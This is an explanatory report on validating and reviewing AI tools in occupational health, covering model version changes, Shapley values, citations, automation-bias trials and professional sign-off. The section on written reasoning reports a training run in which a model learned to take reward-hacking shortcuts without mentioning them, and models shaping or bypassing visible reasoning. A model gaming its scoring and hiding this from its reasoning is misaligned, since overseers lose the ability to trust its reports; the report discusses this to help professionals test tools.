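A hosted LLM runs on its provider's computers, and the health service sends it text and receives answers over the internet. The provider can therefore replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or change the sources used for search. The health service doesn't have to install anything, and the product may keep the same name and screen.

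Suppose a service tests a tool in March on 300 old files of workers with restrictions, and the tool misses three. The physicians conclude that it misses about 1%. In June the provider switches to a new model. The 1% estimate applies only to the old version, which is no longer available.

The new model may well be better on average, but it can make different mistakes. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared LLMs' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, and found that newer models agreed with them markedly more. But if the March model left out heat, and the June model includes heat but leaves out the alcohol test, physicians who have learned to look for missing heat will check the wrong thing. Johnson and Gaissmaier also found that most disagreements arose because the models avoided definite statements. A model that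 makes definite statements more often will agree with the experts more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot because they are no longer hedged.

Most services can't repeat a full validation after each change. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of restrictions, a service would have to test it on about 300 workers with restrictions and find no misses. The Italian site had 38 workers with a limitation or prescription, so each retest would need about eight such sites, and the vendor or a group of services would have to run it. A single service can still keep 30 difficult old cases and run them through the tool every month. Thirty cases are too few to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%, but they would quickly show if the tool had stopped mentioning heat.

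Some developers offer fixed, dated versions. The German trial of chat users and internet searchers used gpt-4-0125-preview, which OpenAI released on 25 January 2024, so readers know which model gave the bad advice about the gardener. "Perplexity Pro, Deep Research" identifies a subscription and a function, but not a model version. Developers eventually retire old versions, so a contract should require advance notice of changes and access to the old version until the service has tested the new one. The service should also save dated copies of the documentation, because developers may change it. Google, for example, states that it may update a model card when it revises the model.

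A validation can also become outdated when the workplace changes. AIHA's example is a model that predicts noise exposure in particular occupations. If the company buys quieter machines or gives the operators new duties, the model's relationship between job title and noise may no longer hold, even though the software has not changed.

### A score that anyone can recalculate

Explanations of a single output are easiest to understand when the whole model is simple. An interpretable model is one whose complete calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of points or a small decision tree. Here is an invented score for the chance of a disabling back injury in the coming year:

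log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × (heavy lifting) + 0.5 × (earlier back pain) + 0.03 × (age − 40)

Heavy lifting and earlier back pain each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The odds are the probability of injury divided by the probability of no injury, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To turn the result back into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A 50-year-old warehouse worker with both factors has log-odds of −3 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −1.4, which is a probability of about 20%. If the same worker did no heavy lifting, the log-odds would be −2.2 and the probability about 10%.

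A physician who reads the formula can see what it leaves out. It has no term for how heavy the sacks are, how often the worker lifts them, or whether there is a hoist. It also adds the same 0.8 for lifting whether or not the worker has had back trouble, although a physician may believe that lifting is worse for an already damaged back. Finding either problem in an opaque model would take a series of experiments.

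### Shapley values

When a model is too complicated to read, software can estimate how much each input contributed to one result. This is feature attribution, and many such methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The software starts from a reference worker and adds the real worker's characteristics one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on what has already been added, so the method averages over every possible order. For factor i:

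φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S have the real worker's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

The invented score gives a risk of 4.7% for the reference person, a 40-year-old who does no heavy lifting and has had no back pain. Heavy lifting raises the risk by 5.2 percentage points if it is added first, 7.9 if added after back pain, 6.7 if added after age, and 9.8 if added after both. Weighting these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives heavy lifting a Shapley value of 7.4 points. The values for earlier back pain and age are 4.7 and 2.9, and the three values add up to the whole rise from 4.7% to 19.8%, apart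 from rounding.

| Factor | Shapley value if the reference worker does no heavy lifting | Shapley value if the reference worker also lifts | Predicted risk if only this factor is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy lifting | 7.4 points | 0 points | 10% |
| Earlier back pain | 4.7 points | 6.1 points | 13% |
| Ten years over 40 | 2.9 points | 3.7 points | 15% |

The choice of reference worker can reverse the practical conclusion a professional draws from a chart of contributions. If a vendor compares each person with typical colleagues in the same warehouse, and all of them lift, then lifting explains none of the difference between them. The chart will attribute one worker's higher risk entirely to age and a bad back, which are reasons to move the worker. If the vendor instead compares the same worker with someone who does no lifting, the chart will attribute the risk mainly to the task. The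 model and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so a professional needs to know the reference group before acting on the chart.

A factor's Shapley value also differs from the predicted benefit of changing that factor. In the model, ending the heavy lifting would cut this worker's risk by 9.8 points, but the Shapley value for heavy lifting is 7.4. An employer who read 7.4 as the benefit of a hoist would underestimate the reduction in risk that the model predicts.

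A model with three factors has eight possible combinations of them, but one with 30 has more than a billion, so software tests a sample and the explanation is approximate. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of exposure to vibration, but the model's predictions for them still affect the explanation of a real worker's result.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. Suppose the employer reviews every worker with a predicted risk above 15%. The 50-year-old's predicted risk would be below 15% without the heavy lifting, without the earlier back pain, or at age 38.

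Only the lifting can be changed. Software that searches for the smallest change to the inputs may still suggest altering something fixed, such as the worker's age, unless its developer has marked which inputs people can alter. In occupational health, the developer should mark the features of the job and have the software search those first, so that the result supports the hierarchy of controls.

A professional can also use the invented score to compare moving the worker with changing the work. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old does light work in the same warehouse, with a predicted risk of 3.6%. If the manager swaps the two workers' jobs, the older worker's risk falls to 10% and the younger one's rises to 7.6%. Among 100 such pairs, the expected number of injuries falls from about 23 to 18. If the employer instead buys hoists that end the heavy lifting, the number falls to about 14 without moving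 anyone.

This calculation assumes that heavy lifting causes the extra risk, which the score cannot establish. Its coefficients show only that people who did heavy lifting were injured more often than others of the same age and back history. The crews who lift most might also drive forklifts over a broken floor, and the jolting might be what injures them. Because the score has no term for vibration, the coefficient for lifting would include its effect. Installing hoists would then lower the displayed risk to 10% without preventing any injuries. The true effect of lifting could also be larger than the coefficient of 0.8 suggests, because workers whose backs can't take the strain tend to leave heavy jobs, and those who remain are unusually robust.

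An employer could test whether hoists reduce injuries by installing them at some depots before others, ideally in random order, and comparing injuries. It need not wait for the results to make heavy lifts easier, because there are already good biomechanical reasons to do so. The tool's explanation is still a reason to inspect the task, and the inspector should check the floor as well as the sacks.

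### Interpretable models or better validation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. An explanation produced by separate software only approximates the opaque model, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong about what the model did, and the person reading it can't tell when. Rudin also disputes that opacity makes models more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as age, job and medical history, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones.

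Others would rather have evidence that a tool works. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out, also in 2019, that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Evidence of its effects justified prescribing it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map over an X-ray may show which area influenced the model without showing what the model detected there, and a doctor can easily assume it detected the right thing. They recommended thorough testing on varied populations.

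Both camps distrust explanations that developers add to an opaque model after building it. They disagree about whether to use a simple model instead or to validate the opaque one against outcomes. The choice depends on whether a simple model can perform the task well enough and whether anyone can collect the outcome data that validation requires.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for risk scores in occupational health, because the inputs are few and meaningful. These scores are also harder to validate than radiology tools. A biopsy or later scan can often show whether a radiology reading was correct, but even a large study of risk scores may fail to count workers who were wrongly excluded from work. A visible formula at least lets the physician, the safety professional and the worker object to a particular term. A vendor of an opaque score should have to show that it performs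 meaningfully better than a simple one.

The argument doesn't apply to photographs or free text, because nobody can write a short formula for reading a medical file. Developers can still keep the opaque part small. An LLM could extract facts from the file, such as the date of a seizure or the weight of a load, and a readable set of rules could turn those facts into a suggestion. The British referral system described earlier used a rule of this sort to combine its agents' findings. A physician can check an extracted date against the file in seconds. But fixed rules cope badly with unusual combinations of illness and work, so the software needs a "no rule applies" outcome that hands the case over without a suggestion.

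AIHA advises professionals who still use an opaque model to tell stakeholders clearly when they can't interpret how it works. That is honest, but it doesn't help the employer or the worker judge the result, so the professional should also say what testing the tool has had. Finding out whether explanations lead people to better decisions requires experiments with professionals.

### Citations to source documents

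When an LLM answers from documents, the most useful explanation is often a page reference. Commonly, the software splits the files into passages, searches for those that seem relevant, and gives them to the LLM with the question. The LLM then cites them in its answer. If a draft assessment rates noise as low and cites page 41 of an old survey, the safety professional can open that page and may find that the measurements predate two new saws.

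An AI tool may cite a source that does not exist, as happened in the German trial. It may also cite a source that does not contain the claim, or one that contains the claim while another page contradicts it. Healey and colleagues tell professionals to check AI responses against the source documents. This catches an invented source at once and an unsupported claim after some reading. To find a contradicting page, the professional has to read material that the tool did not cite.

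Omissions are even harder to detect. For the analysis of the Italian risk assessment, Vella and colleagues describe a validation process that checked whether the cited laws were in force and whether the output was consistent with the latest national guidelines and case law. Checking the cited laws will catch one that parliament has repealed, but it can't reveal a relevant law that the tool never cited. The tetanus and alcohol tests missing from the tool's surveillance plans were omissions of this kind. AIHA describes a similar problem with using LLMs to screen research for new exposure limits, because an LLM cannot find a study whose title and abstract don't exist in digital form. The resulting report could have accurate references and still leave out the older research on a chemical.

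A correct citation also shows only where a statement came from. An LLM might propose a lifting limit and cite a real spine examination from the worker's file, even though last year's fitness certificate in the same file determined the result.

### Why written reasoning may leave things out

Many LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A physician may find this the most natural kind of explanation, since it reads like a colleague's notes. It can also be informative, because an LLM bases each word on the text so far, including its own reasoning. But the written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

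Developers improve a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

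*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's safety report, which shows that the model had not become more honest in its work. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

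The 36.4% comes from a small training run that was not part of any product, so it is not an estimate of how often commercial tools conceal something. The initial 11.2% is just as relevant to a physician, because it means that about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned before the penalty took effect.

A vendor of occupational health software could cause the same problem with good intentions. If customers object when the tool's reasoning refers to a worker's age, the vendor might train the model to avoid such references. The model might then stop using age, or it might keep using it without mentioning it. The physician would see the same explanation either way. Training a model on physicians' ratings of its explanations carries a similar risk, because it would reward whatever physicians find convincing.

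Models also differ in how far they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at launch because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist, so the launch documentation could not have warned buyers. Even a complete transcript may leave out some of a model's reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

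A health service can test whether a tool's stated reasoning omits something that affected its recommendation, without access to the model's internals. It can take 20 old files, delete the previous fitness decision from a copy of each, and run both versions through the tool several times, because an LLM's answers vary from one run to the next. If removing the old decision consistently changes the recommendation, but the reasoning never mentioned that decision, the reasoning was incomplete. The same test works for age, sex or a diagnosis that should make no difference to the job.

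AIHA warns that when a tool carries out several steps on its own, it can be difficult to reconstruct why it switched on a fan or withheld a work permit. A log of which files the tool opened, which searches it ran and what came back helps if ordinary software records it, rather than the LLM. If the tool's reasoning refers to a scan of the worker's spine but the log shows that the tool never opened the scan, the physician knows to disregard that part of the advice.

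## How professionals check AI output, and when checking fails

Knowing a tool's weaknesses protects workers only if someone uses that knowledge to catch wrong outputs. In professional review, a qualified person checks an output and has the power to change or reject it. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently, though employers and vendors often present professional review as the main safeguard.

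### From the file to the decision

Suppose a tool's draft lists an electrician at the Italian site as fit without limitations. A careful physician starts by reading the worker's file, asking about symptoms, examining the worker and finding out what the job now involves. This takes medical competence and knowledge of the work, and the physician usually needs to have visited the site to know the work well enough. A physician who has never watched the crew climb a pylon may not realise how much slight dizziness matters.

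The physician then reads the draft alongside the original records. A summary of them by the same tool is a poor substitute, because an LLM that missed a note about fainting when it classed the electrician as fit may well leave the note out of the summary too.

Comparing the draft with the other evidence takes the most time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a computer security paper that draws on older research into automation, separates errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A safety professional who checks the Italian tool's hazard list for electricians line by line will find every line correct and still miss the summer heat, which the list omits but anyone who walks round the site in July will notice. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence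 of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Checking can be hard in occupational health because the evidence may be half a day's drive away.

The physician needs the authority to change or reject the draft. A physician whose client expects all verdicts by the evening may see an error and leave it uncorrected, and so may a safety professional whose manager has already sent the crew out. Software can add to the pressure: if accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, tired people will accept more drafts.

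### Errors caught and errors added

Reviewers sometimes change a correct output to a wrong one, so a review can leave more errors than it found. A simple model shows when this happens:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The table applies the formula to 1,000 drafts, using invented numbers with f fixed at 2%.

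| Wrong drafts before review | Share caught (d) | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct drafts the reviewer spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (e = 5%) | 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 50 (e = 5%) | 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 (5.4%) |
| 10 (e = 1%) | 60% | 4 | 20 | 24 (2.4%) |
| 10 (e = 1%) | 30% | 7 | 20 | 27 (2.7%) |

If a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of a tool's correct outputs, and the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of its errors to do more good than harm. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer would leave about 20 mistakes per 1,000 outputs instead of 10, even after catching every error the tool made. Reviewers therefore need better reasons for changing an output as tools improve.

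The formula counts every error equally, which a health service should not do. A reviewer who stops one worker with uncontrolled seizures from climbing pylons, but orders two unnecessary follow-up checks, has done the right thing even though the total number of errors rises by one.

The share of errors caught (d) depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong drafts conflict with the worker's file and the other 30 conflict only with conditions at the workplace, such as a new task that nobody recorded. A physician who reads the files and catches 15 of the 20 has a d of 30%. If the physician also visits the workplace and catches 15 of the other 30, d rises to 60%. In this invented example, the review reduces errors only if the physician makes the visits, and otherwise adds to them.

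### Experiments with wrong advice

Most experiments on automation bias deliberately give doctors wrong advice and measure how much worse they do. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published an influential one in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), they showed hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that the clinicians worked in 13 US states and each saw six AI predictions, with explanations included or left out at random.

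Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. Explanations did not restore the lost accuracy, even though they revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of explanations that highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses.

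Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

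Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

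The advice is probably wrong more often in these trials than in ordinary work. A doctor who has accepted 50 sound drafts in a row has much less reason to doubt the next one than a doctor who encounters an error in every second case, so doctors could catch a smaller share of errors in daily practice than in the trials.

Doctors can fail to notice that an AI tool is unreliable even when they see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors treat 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were false. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the result after each decision, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of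 the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

Fitness decisions offer even less chance to learn, because wrongful exclusions tend to stay hidden. When a worker moves to other duties and then has a year without incident, the restriction seems to have worked, even if it was unnecessary.

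### Reviewing a tool that is usually right

A trial with planted errors measures the harm from bad advice, but it doesn't show what happens when most advice is good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors in 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

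In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those 92, so d was 34%. Their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so f was 10%. The formula then gives a final error rate of 17.4%. The doctors were much more accurate with CORA than without it, but CORA alone would have been more accurate than the doctors using it.

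Doctors were more likely to follow CORA when a citation seemed to support its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor adopted the correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support CORA, and in two of 25 where none did. These groups are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. An occupational physician should be most careful with a wrong draft that cites a real page.

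A professional who agrees with a wrong AI output may have made the same error independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during some consultations and ran unseen in the others. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see its suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not. (One author is affiliated with the assistant's vendor.) When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of cases where the doctor could see the suggestions and 38.8% where they were hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

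In 38.8% of such cases, doctors made the same mistake as the tool without seeing its output, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. This matters for anyone planning a review, because reviewers are least likely to catch the errors they would have made themselves.

Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists and other experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of the 25% decision threshold 67 times, and in 38 of these cases their first estimate had been on the correct side. The rate of these changes from right to wrong stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting estimates appeared to be further from the truth.

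Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers trained software to identify which notes came from doctors whose patients had used the chatbot. The software did little better than guessing, and these notes did not differ significantly from other doctors' notes in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's text, they would probably have left a detectable pattern. But the doctors in the trial also spoke to each patient themselves, which a physician working through a queue of drafts may not do.

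### Evidence from closer to occupational health

The doctors in these experiments were diagnosing or treating patients, whereas studies closer to occupational health have measured other things. *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* reports an Italian survey from 2024 and 2025 that included a scenario in which occupational health specialists rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with ChatGPT's diagnosis of a real, anonymised case. These ratings measure the specialists' opinion of a diagnosis, not whether they would notice a mistake in one.

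In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) tested ChatGPT on risk analyses for a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. After rounds of expert feedback, the results matched the reference analyses completely in all four cases. A safety expert can therefore steer ChatGPT to a good analysis, but the result does not show how many errors a busy engineer would miss in a draft for a machine that has no reference analysis.

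A better experiment would be cheap. Researchers could take 30 old risk assessments, remove one serious hazard from half of them, and ask safety professionals to approve or correct each document. Half of the professionals, chosen at random, would visit the workplace first. The results would give d and f for both groups and show how many more errors professionals catch after a visit, relative to the time it takes.

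### Judging before seeing the output

*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A safety professional might walk the site and write down its five worst hazards before opening the AI's draft. If heat is on the list but missing from the draft, the omission is obvious.

The best recent trial of the order of work does not clearly favour answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, although the AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis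 and next steps. But the AI alone scored about 90%, so following it was usually right. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial cannot show which order protects better against a bad recommendation.

Recording an initial answer also doesn't make people keep it. The dermatologists in the CORA experiment had all written down their own answers, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. But having the first judgement on file lets a health service see such reversals.

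The tool must not receive that first judgement before producing its own. In a sample from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. The researchers suspect that the AI anchored on the doctor's input. If a physician enters a tentative judgement and the AI returns the same one, their agreement is little evidence that the judgement is correct.

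### Second readers and selected cases

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, but whether this reduces the total number of errors depends on how the two settle disagreements. In the earlier example, the tool gets 50 drafts in 1,000 wrong. If two physicians each catch 60% of those errors independently, together they miss only eight. But if either can change a draft alone, and each wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones, they introduce about 38 new errors. That leaves 46 in total, compared with 39 for one reviewer. The two should therefore discuss every disagreement, going back to the worker or the workplace if necessary. Their errors will also overlap more than in this calculation, because they share the same training and read the same file.

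Few services have physicians to spare for this, so some may use other AI models as second readers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light is a promising way to direct attention, but it will stay green when all the models lack the same fact, for example when the PDFs they were given don't mention that the crew has started working on hot roofs.

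Reviewing selected cases in depth can work better than skimming all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service picks 200 of the 1,000 drafts and that these contain 35 of the 50 errors. With more time for each draft, the physicians catch 28 of the 35 errors but introduce errors into three correct drafts. That leaves 25 errors, made up of the seven they missed, the three they introduced and the 15 in drafts that nobody opened.

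This depends on choosing the right 200. A tool's own confidence is a poor guide to what it has omitted, so the service should select cases by facts it can check: work at height, driving, a recent change of duties, or a verdict that takes someone out of a job. It should also review a random sample of the rest, or it will never learn about the 15. Where the physician has to decide every case personally, the service can use the same selection to decide which workers get a longer appointment or a site visit.

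### Testing the reviewers

A service can measure d only if it knows which drafts were wrong, and one way to know is to plant errors. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays. An occupational health service could delete a hazard from some draft risk assessments, or remove a lifting limit from some draft verdicts, and count how many of the changes reviewers notice. The service's software must reverse every planted error before any document goes out.

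If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate d is probably between about 46% and 72%. This range is wide, but all of it is above the 38% that the invented tool required. The test should include omissions, since a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong numbers may still miss a hazard that was left out. It should also assess the service as well as the individual reviewer, because a low score may be the result of a manager allowing only four minutes per file.

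Override rates, the share of drafts that reviewers change, are much easier to collect but also to misread. In the first row of the table, the reviewer corrects 30 wrong drafts and spoils 19 good ones, which gives an override rate of 4.9% and leaves 39 errors. Another reviewer who corrected 15 and spoiled 34 would have the same override rate but leave 69 errors. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make a related criticism of research on clinical AI, arguing that reliance and acceptance rates often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians.

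An override rate near zero is still a warning when the tool has known faults. At the Italian site, an honest review would have changed the hazard lists for six of the eight jobs. If a physician's overrides mostly make drafts more lenient, and mostly for one large client, somebody should ask why. A second professional should regularly examine a sample of changed and unchanged drafts to find out which decisions were right.

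### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers learned to spot errors by doing the work themselves, and a tool that does the work for them may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the introduction of AI that highlights polyps. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

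A review that worked at first would gradually become less effective if physicians lost their skills. If a service measures a d of 60% in the first year and its physicians then stop forming their own judgements, d might fall to 30% a few years later. With the invented tool, errors after review would then rise from 3.9% to 5.4%, even though the tool had not changed.

Young professionals may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on LLM-assisted office work in which people who got fluent help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A trainee hygienist who has only corrected drafts may never have learned to notice a solvent smell, or a fan that somebody switched off because of the noise. Employers that plan to replace retiring safety staff with AI will also lose the people who could have taught trainees to notice such things.

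In *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), Shawn Galloway argues that companies investing in AI to prevent accidents may weaken people's ability to recover when something unexpected happens. Galloway doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible because a crew that relies on a camera to detect danger gets less practice at looking for it.

Services can maintain the skill by having professionals do some cases entirely without the tool, perhaps on one clinic day in ten. Trainees should do many more. Services can also use these cases to check whether unaided accuracy is falling, which they couldn't do if professionals used the tool for every case.

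### When the tool is more accurate than the reviewer

Checking a tool's output may harm workers if the tool makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this argument about medicine in an August 2026 JAMA essay. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they rely partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results where people were better than AI but worsened them where AI was better. One reason may be that experts tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and most of their evidence comes from simulations, but the CORA experiment follows the same pattern.

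An earlier trial with a general-purpose chatbot did too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The gap has since grown. In the study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. TechCrunch pointed out that hospitals usually give the hardest cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did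 not test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Even so, a generalist who overruled the system on such cases without additional information would usually be wrong.

Occupational health differs from simulated cases, where a system can get an answer by asking a good question, mainly because some information is not available until somebody visits the workplace. A worker listed in the file as an electrician may spend most of the week driving, and a hoist that the employer bought may stand unused because it slows the job down. A tool that relied on the file would reach the wrong conclusion even if its medical reasoning were perfect, and a physician with weaker reasoning could correct it after an hour on site. Better sensors and cameras will narrow the physician's advantage,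 while reducing workers' privacy, but someone will still have to notice what they do not record.

Physicians have this advantage only if they use it. One who only reads the same PDFs the tool was given has no extra information, and for that kind of review the objection is hard to answer. A service that wants to keep such a check should compare the tool alone with the tool plus a reviewer, on cases where the right answer later became known. If the tool does better alone at a narrow task, such as extracting dates or sorting referrals, the service should let it do that task alone and check samples of its output. The physicians can then spend the saved hours examining workers and visiting workplaces, provided the employer does not cut those hours from the contract.

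## Sign-off, records and fair accountability

After reviewing a draft, a professional usually signs it, and other people rely on the signature. A manager books medical checks from a signed surveillance plan, and a repair crew follows a signed procedure. They rarely know whether the signer spent an afternoon at the depot or a few seconds at a screen before signing.

### What a signature should attest

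A signature on a risk assessment can mean that the signer wrote it, checked it or merely received it. A safety professional who writes an assessment from scratch has usually checked the facts while writing it. When an LLM writes it, someone can sign an assessment that nobody has thought through.

SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes a warning letter that the FDA, the US drug regulator, sent to the drug manufacturer Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. The company had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records, and according to the FDA, it had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance. It had the kind of documents inspectors ask for, but they were not evidence that anyone had considered how to make the product safely.

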